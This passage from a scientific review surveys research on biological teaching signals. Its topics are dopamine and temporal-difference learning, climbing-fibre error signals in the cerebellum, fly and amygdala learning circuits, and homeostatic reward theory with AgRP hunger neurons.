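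TD's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into situations, which nobody can observe directly. Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every possible division. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues, in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, used this freedom to defend TD. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. The mice's licking and dopamine response to the original cue fell if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if a second cue preceded them. A TD model with a suitable representation of the gaps between trials fitted both results, whereas the backward-looking model wrongly predicted a fall in the second case. TD can therefore account for an effect that seemed to favour its rival, but it is hard to refute if its defenders can always redefine the situations.

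### A circuit that computes the difference

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the temporal-difference computation in the brain. They first gave mice an odour followed by stimulation of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, with no natural reward. Over many days, dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come. These responses were small, about 5 per cent of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Accumbens neurons with D1 dopamine receptors also responded more and more to the odour, and their response returned to baseline only later in the trial. These D1 neurons behaved like $V$ and the dopamine neurons like $\delta$.

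The team then took mice that had not learned the task and stimulated the D1 neurons in seven different patterns. When the stimulation began, dopamine rose briefly. When it stopped, dopamine fell. During steady stimulation it settled slightly below its baseline, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. A circuit that computed only the rate of change of its input would have returned to baseline, but the continuous form of the TD error, without reward, has a second term:

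$$\delta(t) = \frac{dV}{dt} + V \ln \gamma$$

If $V$ is constant, the first term is 0. The second term is negative whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, because the value of a reward should rise as the reward gets closer. Campbell and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 0.53 per second from the size of the dip. That is close to the 0.56 that other researchers had found in mice performing a task, but a third group had found about 0.9.

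Artificial stimulation activates many D1 neurons together, which ordinary learning may not do, so the team also tested a natural reward. When they silenced the accumbens with a drug, dopamine neurons responded less to an odour that predicted water and much more to the water that followed it. Their response to unexpected water did not change. These results are expected if the accumbens supplies the learned prediction and the drug removes it.

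This is the best evidence so far that the brain has the parts for TD learning, but it does not explain the results of the behavioural tests. With $\gamma$ at 0.53 per second, moving a reward from 3 to 9 seconds after a cue should shrink the cue's value to $0.53^6$, or about 2 per cent of what it was. Even with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the value should fall to about half. Jeong and colleagues saw no significant change. A mixture of neurons with many different discount factors could give more weight to distant rewards, as Campbell and colleagues suggest, but no experiment has yet shown that this explains the results in mice.

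### Rewards that erase a memory

Researchers who challenge the TD account have found two results that standard TD models did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice with a tone followed by sugar water. The mice needed an average of 94 pairings to learn when trials were one minute apart, and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups learned after about the same total time, even though the second group had about a tenth as many pairings. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

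TD would fit the data if $\alpha$ were proportional to the time between rewards, but nothing in the TD rule requires this, whereas the backward-looking model produces the scaling because it learns at each reward. The finding concerns how much the brain learns from a signal, not what the signal contains, so dopamine could still carry an error. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives about the timing of the reward.

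The other result concerns extinction, which was also a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that tones A and B were each followed by sugar half the time. They then played A without sugar until the mice stopped licking in response to it. One group heard only A during this stage, while another also heard B, which was still followed by sugar as before. After B had gone through ordinary extinction as well, the original training resumed. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned it.

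In the backward-looking model, each reward that does not follow A weakens the stored link from reward back to A. In TD learning, nothing changes A's value while A is absent. Some TD models can explain the difference by assuming that the first group treated extinction as a new context and so kept the old memory, while the second did not. The team therefore tested a third group, which heard only A without reward for five days and only B with its sugar on later days. On that account, these mice should have kept the old memory, but they too relearned A slowly. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at the rewards for B, mice in the second procedure kept their memory of A.

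These are the strongest results against standard TD, although "erasure" may be the wrong word. A mouse that had simply lost the memory should learn like a new mouse, but nearly half of the second group did worse. Those mice may also have learned that A meant no sugar. Qian's mice, by contrast, kept responding to their first cue despite extra rewards after a second one. The two findings are compatible, since Qian's first cue was still followed by rewards and the 2026 experiment measured how fast mice relearned, but a good theory has to explain both.

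Most of the recent evidence comes from Uchida's laboratory and from Vijay Namboodiri's in San Francisco, so tests by others would be especially useful. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) think the field will either greatly improve the TD account or abandon it. They also describe a middle position, in which dopamine carries prediction errors about more than value. For example, some dopamine neurons respond when an animal receives a different reward from the one it expected, even if it likes both equally. This view fits the experiments in which stimulation taught rats which event follows which, and it keeps the best-supported part of the theory. Both camps agree that dopamine at an outcome changes what an animal learns about earlier cues, but they disagree about what the teaching signal contains.

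### What is innate in the dopamine signal?

A TD circuit needs a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction has changed, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result back to the predictor. In the simplest scheme, the hypothalamus and brainstem would supply $r$ and the striatum would supply the learned predictions. The accumbens experiments support the striatum's role, but the reward signal is less cleanly separated than this scheme implies. In 2016 Ju Tian and colleagues recorded from neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons in seven regions of the mouse brain, including the lateral hypothalamus. Many of these neurons carried a mixture of reward and expectation. Some of the adding therefore happens before the signals reach the dopamine neurons, and an experimenter cannot identify one bundle of fibres as carrying $r$ and another as carrying $V$.

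The *trigger* for dopamine release seems to be partly innate. Sugar made inexperienced mice lick at once and released dopamine, but the size of the release changed over many drops. Schultz's monkeys are less informative because they had eaten fruit before. Once learning begins, almost any cue can trigger dopamine release, so dopamine is very different from a signal that comes only from an irritated eye.

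Campbell and colleagues call the wiring from D1 neurons to dopamine neurons hardwired because it computes a temporal difference before any training on the task. But their mice were adults, at least two months old at surgery, and had been learning about food all their lives. The experiment shows that the mice didn't need the task to build the circuit, but not that the genome specified the balance of excitation and inhibition that sets $\gamma$.

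If dopamine always signals the same kind of error, a burst always means the same thing, even though what counts as a reward varies with hunger and other needs. The backward-looking theory also needs an innate starting point, because an animal that looks back from important events must find some events important without training. So the case for a hardwired source of reward doesn't depend on which theory is correct.

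### Separate teachers in the fruit fly

The fruit fly learns about odours in the *mushroom body*, which resembles the cerebellum in some ways. On each side of the brain, about 2,000 *Kenyon cells* correspond to the cerebellum's granule cells, and each responds to a largely random combination of odour signals. Their long parallel axons run through 15 compartments. In 2014 Yoshinori Aso, Gerald Rubin and colleagues mapped the cell types in these compartments, including 20 types of dopamine neuron. Most types project to only one or two compartments, where they can change the connections from Kenyon cells to the local output neurons.

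Electric shock activates dopamine neurons in some compartments, and sugar activates those in others. If experimenters activate these neurons directly while the fly smells an odour, without shock or sugar, the fly later avoids or approaches that odour, depending on which neurons they chose. Dopamine usually weakens the synapses of the Kenyon cells that the odour has just activated. Many of the dopamine neurons for punishment serve compartments whose output promotes approach, so weakening those synapses makes the fly avoid the odour.

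The roles of genome and experience are easier to separate in flies than in mammals. The genome specifies which dopamine neurons serve which compartment, and the layout is much the same from fly to fly, but it can't specify which Kenyon cells will respond to the smell of a particular fruit. Because the fly has separate teaching signals for separate outputs, sugar and shock can change different synapses, which avoids the main weakness of broadcasting a single number.

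Even so, the fly's teaching signals are not purely innate. Output neurons of the mushroom body connect back to dopamine neurons, so learned predictions can influence later teaching. This feedback could subtract an expected outcome from the teaching signal, but an anatomical map cannot show that it does. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) reports behavioural evidence for such a subtraction in crickets, which showed blocking when they learned to associate an odour with salt water.

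### Pain that an animal expects

The teaching signal in fear learning concerns one kind of event. When a tone comes before a painful shock, signals about both reach the *lateral amygdala*, where the synapses that carry the tone signal grow stronger. Part of the pain signal depends on the *periaqueductal grey*, a brainstem region that responds to pain and can also dampen it.

In 2010 Joshua Johansen and colleagues recorded from the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey while rats learned that a sound predicted a shock near the eye. Many neurons responded strongly to an unexpected shock and much less to the same shock after the sound. Switching off the periaqueductal grey reduced the amygdala's response to shock and impaired learning. In 2017 Johansen's laboratory traced a route by which the learned prediction reduces the response to an expected shock, from the central amygdala, which helps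 produce fear responses, back to neurons in the periaqueductal grey that dampen pain signals. When the experimenters blocked this route during expected shocks, the amygdala's responses to them recovered and the rats became more afraid of the sound.

This loop does much the same job as the one from the interpositus to the inferior olive. Pain is an innate trigger that can reach the amygdala whether or not the animal has heard the sound before. But the predictor's output reduces the signal that trains it, so the amygdala receives something closer to an error than to a report of injury. The loop may also reduce the pain itself, which makes it hard to separate a correction to the teaching signal from ordinary pain relief. Subtraction also doesn't explain how fast fear develops. Burke and colleagues found that when shocks came three times further apart, mice learned to freeze at the warning cue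 in a third as many pairings. They had found the same scaling with sugar.

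## Direct tests of climbing fibres, 2013 to 2026

The laser experiments on dopamine had counterparts in the cerebellum, where the debate about teaching signals was older. By 2013, researchers had disagreed for more than forty years about whether climbing fibres carry one. Thompson's laboratory had relied on electric currents, drugs and lesions, all of which affect more than the climbing fibres.

Two objections concerned the signal itself. Climbing fibres often fire for no obvious reason, and their signal seemed to be all or nothing. Once a current in the olive was strong enough to cause a complex spike, a stronger current did not change the spike. Najafi and Medina give the example of someone on a treadmill whose right foot hits an obstacle. An all-or-nothing signal could indicate that the foot should rise, but not how far.

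Changes in the Purkinje cell's ordinary simple spikes, rather than climbing-fibre signals, might do the teaching, perhaps by altering synapses in the cerebellar nuclei. An error usually triggers a quick corrective movement, as an air puff triggers a blink, and simple spikes often change along with that movement. In normal conditioning, the puff activates the climbing fibre and causes the blink almost together, so nobody could tell which of them drove the learning. Experiments on long-term depression had not settled the question either. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* (Kimpo, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2014) cites many studies in which disrupting this depression impaired some kinds of cerebellar learning and left others intact.

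### Can one fibre indicate the size of an error?

A group of climbing fibres could indicate the size of an error by how many fire together. Electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the olive help the fibres fire together, and each neuron in the cerebellar nuclei receives input from many Purkinje cells, so it could respond to the total. But each Purkinje cell has only one climbing fibre, so the size of the group's response can't easily guide changes in that cell's synapses.

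Those changes depend on the calcium that enters the Purkinje cell's dendrites when the climbing fibre fires. The amount helps determine whether the parallel-fibre synapses active at the time weaken or strengthen. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (Zang and De Schutter, 2019) reviews evidence that this amount rises with the number of spikes in the climbing fibre's burst and with excitation from parallel fibres, and falls with inhibition from nearby interneurons. Weakening a synapse takes more calcium than strengthening it. In one experiment, parallel-fibre synapses weakened when their activity was paired with a climbing-fibre burst, but strengthened when it was paired with a single climbing-fibre stimulus. The length of the burst could therefore affect the direction of learning as well as its speed.

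Two findings suggest that animals use this range. More calcium enters the dendrites during sensory events than during spontaneous complex spikes, and the amount reflects the strength of the stimulus from trial to trial. In monkeys tracking a moving target with their eyes, longer complex spikes were associated with larger changes in the Purkinje cells and more learning. But Zang and De Schutter warn that the length of a complex spike is a poor measure of calcium in the dendrites, and that the link between these trial-to-trial changes and lasting memory is unknown. So the evidence that the signal can vary is stronger than the evidence that animals need the variation to learn.

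### Separating the teaching signal from the blink

Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, used optogenetics to separate the climbing fibre's signal from the blink that normally accompanies it. The mice walked on a treadmill with their heads fixed. A white light came on, and usually 300 milliseconds later the mice received either a puff of air to the eye or a laser pulse to chosen neurons. Each session had 90 pairings and 10 trials with the light alone. The team counted a blink as learned if the eyelid closed by more than a tenth before the puff or laser was due.

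A virus injected into the olive delivered the gene for the light-sensitive protein to the climbing fibres, and the dose of the virus mattered.

| What followed the light | Mice | Blink during training | Complex spikes during training | Learned blink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser exciting climbing fibres, standard viral dose | 7 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Laser exciting climbing fibres, one-fifth dose | 4 | Slight twitch | Yes | Yes |
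| Laser exciting Purkinje cells | 4 | Yes | Probably similar events | Yes |
| Laser exciting granule cells | 6 | Yes | No increase | No |
| Puff, with a laser silencing climbing fibres | 4 | Yes | Blocked | No |
| Puff without laser, standard viral dose | 6 | Yes | Much less likely | No |
| Puff without laser, one-fifth dose | 4 | Yes | Normal | Yes |

In the first experiment, the mice learned to blink although the laser had never made them blink. The learned blink developed over several days, as it does with a real puff, and appeared only in the eye served by the stimulated fibres. When the team moved the laser pulse from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the light, the blink also came later. Two control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not learn. Because the protein was in the olive's own cells and their fibres, the result avoids the old problem of current spreading to other pathways.

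Stimulating granule cells, by contrast, did not teach the mice to blink. It reduced the Purkinje cells' simple spikes and closed the eye, but it did not increase complex spikes. So neither a blink nor the fall in simple spikes that produces it is enough to teach a blink.

In the Purkinje cell experiments, something at the start of the laser pulse must have taught the blink, whichever way the cells' simple spikes changed. The success of these experiments therefore doesn't seem to favour the rival theory, even though the laser changed simple spikes directly. At moderate power, simple spikes increased when the laser came on and fell after it stopped, and the mouse blinked as it stopped. Silva and colleagues then made the pulse 200 milliseconds longer or shorter without changing when it began. This moved the blink that the laser caused, but the learned blink kept its timing. At high power, simple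 spikes paused and the mouse blinked as soon as the laser came on, but the learned blink again kept its timing. The team thinks the laser let calcium into the dendrites, as a climbing fibre would. That is plausible, but they recorded electrical signs of such events only at the higher power.

To test whether learning needs climbing fibres, the team used a different protein that lets light silence neurons, and turned the laser on at each puff. The mice still blinked at the puff, so they had evidently felt it, but they did not learn to blink at the light cue. Four control mice with the same protein learned normally, but they received no laser, so this comparison alone can't rule out an effect of the laser light itself.

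The last experiment began by accident and used no laser. Mice given the standard dose of virus had learned well when a laser excited their climbing fibres, but they could not learn from an ordinary puff. Cutting the dose fivefold restored learning, so the protein had apparently interfered with the fibres' normal activity. Silva and colleagues write that "even subtle reductions" in climbing-fibre signals block learning, but the reduction was small only for spontaneous firing. Puffs became much less likely to cause a complex spike, and the complex spikes that did occur came late. The experiment therefore shows that mice cannot learn when they lose much of the puff's signal, which is less surprising than failure after a small loss.

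These results are strong evidence that the reflex is not the teaching signal for this response. Mice learned from climbing-fibre activity even when they didn't blink, and they failed to learn when they blinked but had too little of that activity. The groups had only two to seven animals, and the experimenters knew which treatment each mouse had received. But the main comparisons were between mice that learned well and mice that hardly learned at all, so chance or a small bias is an unlikely explanation. The experiments don't show where the memory ends up. Silva and colleagues suggest that changes in the cerebellar cortex may come first and then guide changes in the nuclei, which would fit Thompson's evidence that the essential memory is in the interpositus.

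### Errors that do not teach

A climbing fibre can respond strongly to an error without causing the expected change. Kimpo and colleagues found this in the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the image on the retina still by turning the eyes in the opposite direction to the head. If the image slips, the cerebellum adjusts the strength of the reflex. The experimenters moved the visual scene in the opposite direction to the head to strengthen the reflex, and in the same direction to weaken it.

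The team recorded from two monkeys during both kinds of training. The same climbing fibres responded to the slipping image equally strongly in both, but during head turns in opposite directions. Because each fibre fired on only some trials, the team could compare trials that had the same slip but differed in whether the fibre fired. When the training strengthened the reflex, a climbing-fibre spike on one trial lowered the Purkinje cell's response on the next by about 8 simple spikes a second, and there was no such drop without a climbing-fibre spike. When the training weakened the reflex, a climbing-fibre spike had no such effect in the same cells, although their responses still changed gradually.

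Consistent with this, when the team used light to imitate the climbing fibres' error signals, they could strengthen the reflex but not weaken it. They concluded that the state of the cerebellar circuit determines whether a climbing-fibre signal changes any synapses. If so, something else must teach the animal to weaken the reflex. Silva and colleagues' conclusion that climbing fibres are essential therefore applies to the learned blink and perhaps to similar responses, but not necessarily to everything the cerebellum learns.

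Learning does seem to require climbing fibres for a different eye movement. Mice turn their eyes to follow a moving scene, and they follow it more closely with practice. In *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) put mice inside a rotating striped drum for five ten-minute sessions. In eight control mice, the size of the eye movements relative to the drum's movement almost doubled. The team silenced the climbing fibres of nine other mice during the sessions, and those mice did not improve significantly.

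In other mice, the team silenced the fibres for either 30 minutes or six hours after training, or briefly during a test the next day. None of this affected the memory. The "phase" in the title therefore means acquisition as a whole, rather than storing or using what the mouse has learned. This fits a teaching signal, since a predictor should work without one once it is trained. The result for storage is less certain than the one for acquisition. The team recorded the effect of silencing in a different part of the cerebellum, and for only 40 minutes, so they did not confirm that it lasted six hours. The journal eLife rated the findings "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete".

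### Complex spikes at a tone

Ohmae and Medina (2015), in *Climbing fibers encode a temporal-difference prediction error during cerebellar learning in mice*, found that climbing fibres signal a prediction error, whereas all these earlier experiments could be explained by fibres that signal only a puff or a slipping image. They trained seven mice with a tone or light that came 220 milliseconds before a puff, and recorded from Purkinje cells in the eyelid region.

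In 34 of these cells, an unexpected puff reliably caused complex spikes. The response was smaller when the mouse had blinked in anticipation, and the complex spike rate fell below normal when the mouse blinked but no puff came. The inhibitory loop from the interpositus to the olive should produce these errors. The protection of a closed eyelid can't fully explain the smaller response. Hull points out that even when the mouse failed to blink, complex spikes were less likely after an expected puff than after an unexpected one.

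Unexpectedly, the same fibres also fired at the tone or light in trained mice, though most did not in untrained mice. This response came at a fixed delay after the cue, even in a mouse trained with a longer wait before the puff, and it occurred on trials without a blink, so eyelid movement could not have caused it. Dopamine neurons behave in much the same way, so Ohmae and Medina described the signal as a temporal-difference error.

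The match is imperfect because climbing fibres also fired at unfamiliar sounds and lights that had never preceded a puff, until the mice had been exposed to them for several days. Ohmae and Medina treat this as a separate signal for novelty. They also could not follow individual fibres through the weeks of training, so the idea that a fibre gradually acquires its response to the tone rests on comparing different cells in trained and untrained mice.

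The olive's inhibitory loop can cancel the effect of a puff, but it can't by itself make a fibre fire at the tone, so the tone must reach the olive through some excitatory path. Ohmae and Medina mention inputs from the cerebral cortex and possibly from the superior colliculus. Hull lists as an open question whether the olive computes such learned signals or receives them from other regions.

### Complex spikes for a reward

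*Coordinated cerebellar climbing fiber activity signals learned sensorimotor predictions* (2018) points out that most of the classic evidence comes from tasks in which an innate pathway already links the stimulus to the movement. Mice in that study performed a task with an arbitrary link between a visual signal and an arm movement that earned a reward. The climbing fibres fired more for correct movements than for wrong ones, the opposite of what a motor error signal should do.

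Heffley and Hull (2019), in *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*, then removed the need for a correct movement. Mice looked at vertical stripes on a screen. When the stripes turned horizontal for a tenth of a second, a drop of saccharin solution followed 600 milliseconds later, whatever the mouse did. The experimenters detected complex spikes by imaging calcium in the Purkinje cells' dendrites, and they found different patterns in three neighbouring regions on the side of the cerebellum:

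- In *lobule simplex*, complex spikes followed the reward before training and the visual cue after it. An unexpected reward still caused them in trained mice.
- In *Crus I*, they followed the cue from the start, but more strongly after training. An unexpected reward caused them only once the mice had learned what the cue meant.
- In *Crus II*, they continued to follow the reward after training, and a response to the cue appeared as well.

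Neither the timing of the mice's licks nor their other movements, measured with a sensor sensitive enough to register breathing, explained the new responses. But complex spikes did not become rarer in any of the regions when an expected reward failed to arrive, so the responses were not a complete temporal-difference error. A drop is hard to detect in fibres that fire so rarely, although Ohmae and Medina did detect one. Heffley and Hull suggest that a drop might appear in other regions of the cerebellum, and they mention dopamine neurons in which it emerged only very late in training.

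Monkeys have similar signals. Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (*Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, 2019) began each trial of an eye-movement task with a cue that told the monkey how large its reward would be. Climbing fibres became more active at the cue for a large reward but not at the cue for a small one. When the reward came, its size did not affect the fibres' activity. The fibres evidently responded to something the monkeys had learned about the cues, rather than to the amount of liquid they received.

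### Reinforcement learning in the cerebellum

If climbing fibres can carry information about rewards, the cerebellum might learn some things by trial and error as well as by correction. In *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning*, Kuriyama, Yoshimura and Yamazaki (2025) built a computer model of the circuit that learns by trial and error. In the model, climbing fibres signal punishment, certain interneurons learn to predict how much punishment is still to come, and Purkinje cells learn how strongly to avoid each possible action.

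No neuron in the model carries the temporal-difference error, and a little calculus shows why none has to. With reward included, the continuous form of the error is

$$\delta = r + \frac{dV}{dt} - \frac{V}{\tau_r}$$

Here $r$ is negative for a punishment, and $-1/\tau_r$ takes the place of the discount term $\ln \gamma$. A three-factor rule would change a synapse in proportion to $\int \delta z\,dt$. The flag $z$ again builds up and fades, with $dz/dt = f - z/\tau_z$, where $f$ is large when the input and the receiving cell fire together. If the flag is empty at the beginning and end of a trial, integration by parts gives

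$$\int \delta z\,dt = \int \left[\, r z + \left(\frac{1}{\tau_z} - \frac{1}{\tau_r}\right) V z - V f \,\right] dt$$

The rate of change of $V$ no longer appears, so the synapse needs only $r$ from the climbing fibre, $V$ from the interneurons and its own recent activity. A climbing fibre could therefore carry an innate punishment signal without subtracting any prediction, and the circuit could still learn as if it received the full error.

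The model learned to blink in time in all ten simulated runs. It also learned a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. After about 600 attempts, it succeeded roughly 80 per cent of the time. These results show that a circuit like the cerebellum's could learn from rewards and punishments, but not that the cerebellum does. The model also fits the recordings poorly. If climbing fibres carried only the punishment, they should respond as strongly to an expected puff as to an unexpected one, and they should not fire at the tone.

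Experimental evidence that climbing fibres can reinforce an action is recent and limited. In *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026) trained mice to make a pushing movement for a delayed dopamine reward delivered directly into the brain, so the mice had nothing to eat or drink. Most of the climbing fibres fired just after the dopamine. The team then rewarded untrained mice only by stimulating their climbing fibres, and these mice learned to make a modest number of pushes. In the model, climbing-fibre activity instead discourages whatever the animal has just done. The finding and the model could both be right if different parts of the cerebellum use the signal differently, but then no single label such as "reward" or "punishment" would fit all climbing fibres.

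The theory of Marr, Albus and Ito has survived these findings in outline. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, still describe each Purkinje cell as learning to predict its climbing fibre's activity from the pattern of activity in its parallel fibres. They also report the first direct evidence for Marr's idea that granule cells recode their inputs to keep similar situations apart. But they think most of the human cerebellum serves cognition rather than movement, and researchers don't know what signals the climbing fibres carry there, so the theory lacks an essential part for those regions.

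In recordings from animals doing reward tasks, climbing fibres often fire at a surprising outcome whether it is better or worse than expected. Suppose a predictor expects a reward of 0.5. The prediction should rise if the reward is 1 and fall if it is 0. A fibre that fires the same way in both cases indicates that the prediction was wrong, but not whether to raise or lower it. Such a signal might speed up learning or direct attention, but it can't serve as the signed error that supervised learning needs. Animal experiments are of little help for language, and activity in the human olive is still hard to measure with brain scanners. Diedrichsen and McDougle therefore recommend studying each loop between the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex separately, without assuming that they all do the same thing.

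### An innate wire with a partly learned message

In the blink circuit, an air puff triggers the teaching signal through an innate path, without training. But a tone can come to trigger the signal too, so a teaching signal with an innate path can still have learned triggers.

The effect of the signal on the eyelid's predictor appears to change much less. Silva's mice learned to blink from artificial complex spikes, though nothing had touched their eyes, and the learned blink was timed to those spikes. This raises a difficulty for the temporal-difference account. If the complex spikes at a tone teach in the same way, a mouse that regularly sees a light before the tone should learn to close its eye when the tone starts, about a fifth of a second before the puff. Moving an error to an earlier cue is useful for predicting value, but less useful for timing a blink. Ohmae and Medina left open whether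 the spikes at the tone teach anything. A gate like the one Kimpo and colleagues proposed could prevent those spikes from teaching.

Learning matters more in the regions that respond to reward. In Crus I, an unexpected drop of saccharin caused no complex spikes until the mice had learned that a visual cue predicted saccharin. The genome may determine which Purkinje cells these climbing fibres reach, but much of the signal they carry depends on what the rest of the brain has already learned.

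## Hunger, thirst and sickness neurons, 2014 to 2026

A mouse that has just eaten will do little work for another pellet, and Pavlov's dogs learned slowly or not at all from food when they were full. Yet the Rescorla–Wagner rule and temporal-difference learning both take the size of a reward as given. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin proposed that the brain calculates this size from the state of the body. Their theory revives the psychologist Clark Hull's idea, influential in the 1940s and 1950s, that something is rewarding if it reduces a *drive*.

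### Reward as a fall in drive

The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to their set points. If $h_i$ is the present level of variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the drive $D$ and the reward $r$ are

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

Here $H$ stands for all the present levels together, and $K$ is the change that an outcome, such as a meal, makes to them. The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. When both are 1, the drive is the sum of the absolute deviations. (Keramati and Gutkin call this case Euclidean distance, which is correct only for a single variable.)

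With one variable and $n = 2m$, the drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose a pellet raises an animal's energy level by one unit.

| Units below the set point | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The pellet is worth most to the hungriest animal and is a mild punishment for one that needs nothing. To the animal four units short of its set point, a meal of four units is worth 16, but a meal of eight is worth 0 because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below. Under the formula, a certain meal is also worth more than a gamble that yields the same amount on average. Two units for certain are worth 12 to this animal, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 8 on average.

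A second need can reduce the value of food. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the pellet's value falls from 7 to about 4.3 if the animal is also four units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin mention a similar effect in real animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

If reducing a need is rewarding, an animal might seem to have a reason to create needs. But going two units below the set point costs 4, and coming back earns only 4, so without discounting the round trip gains nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain counts for 3.6 and the animal ends up 0.4 worse off. The same holds for any route back to the set point. Let $D_0$ be the drive at the start and $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on the drives after each step. The total discounted reward is

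$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The animal cannot change $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. So the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of future drives smallest. If $\gamma$ were 1, the last term would vanish and the total reward would depend only on where the animal started and finished. A route that took it close to death would then earn as much as a direct one. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount future rewards. The proof shows that discounting makes this kind of reward work well, but not that animals evolved it for this purpose.

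Timing is also a problem for the theory, because food and water take time to change the body but dopamine neurons respond to them at once. The theory therefore assumes that taste provides an estimate, $\hat{K}$, of how a food will affect the body, and that the brain calculates the reward from this estimate. In an experiment McFarland published in 1969, thirsty birds learned to peck a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The total amount of water that satisfied them was the same by either route. So an animal may not learn how to relieve a need from the event that relieves it.

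Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy, as an overestimate of $K$. They model very palatable food by adding a bonus, $T$, that doesn't depend on need. If $T$ is 2, a pellet eaten at the set point is worth +1 instead of −1, so the animal overeats. With this bonus, discounting also no longer stops the animal from creating a need in order to satisfy it. Going one unit short is worth −1, and eating a pellet then is worth +3, or 2.7 after discounting, so the animal gains 1.7 by making itself hungry before it eats.

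Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps it never went beyond 40 units, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. But animals don't always get such gradual warnings, since a single meal may contain enough poison to kill. The theory also doesn't yet explain rewards such as company or novelty, which have no obvious set point. Where it does apply, the genome would have to supply the set points and the drive function, while $\hat{K}$ could be innate, learned or both.

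### Hunger neurons that fall silent before the meal

If any cells represent the drive for food, *AgRP neurons* are the best candidates. They are named after agouti-related peptide, which they release. They lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and respond to hormones that reflect the body's energy stores. Fasting makes them more active. Activating them artificially makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them stops a mouse from eating.

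In 2015, researchers recorded these neurons in awake mice for the first time and found that they fell silent within seconds when a hungry mouse saw or smelled food. A learned cue for food had the same effect, and the drop was often complete before the first bite. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) describes both these rapid changes and slower ones that track the body's energy balance. The probable AgRP neurons in that study also fired more in the afternoon than in the morning, although mice eat little then, so their activity is evidently not a simple command to eat.

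That year Betley and colleagues argued that hunger and thirst neurons drive learning because their activity is unpleasant. Mice avoided places and flavours they had experienced while their AgRP neurons were active. On this view, an animal learns to do whatever switches the neurons off, and finding food switches them off before the food reaches the stomach. This is close to the 2014 theory, with AgRP activity as the drive and its fall as the reward.

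Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, asked how neurons that stop firing before a meal could make an animal eat it. They used light to activate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour without food, then turned off the light and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast, and they did so on the first trial, so the effect did not depend on training. Just one minute of stimulation increased the amount eaten over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. When food arrived half an hour after the stimulation ended, the mice ate only slightly less.

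AgRP activity therefore seems to build up a lasting state elsewhere in the brain. Thirst works differently. Chen and colleagues activated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the body's fluids. Mice with access to water during the stimulation licked about 500 times, compared with 3 times for unstimulated mice. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on how much the mice drank afterwards.

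The team then tested whether AgRP activity could act as a positive signal. They gave mice two flavours of calorie-free gel, the less preferred one after half an hour of stimulation and the other without stimulation. Four days of this reversed the mice's preference. Mice also pressed a lever to switch their AgRP neurons *on* for five seconds if they had previously been able to eat while doing so. Mice that had trained without food hardly pressed it. When each press instead switched the neurons off for 20 seconds, the mice did not learn to press.

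Chen and colleagues concluded that AgRP activity makes food more rewarding. They reconciled this with the 2015 results by noting that Betley's group had measured the effect of ongoing activity without food, whereas Chen's group had measured the effect that remained after the activity stopped. Their experiments do not rule out an unpleasant signal. The gel arrived just as the stimulation ended, so relief could have added to its appeal. And if the effects of AgRP activity last for half an hour, a 20-second pause may bring too little relief for mice to press a lever for it. But relief cannot easily explain why mice worked to turn the neurons on.

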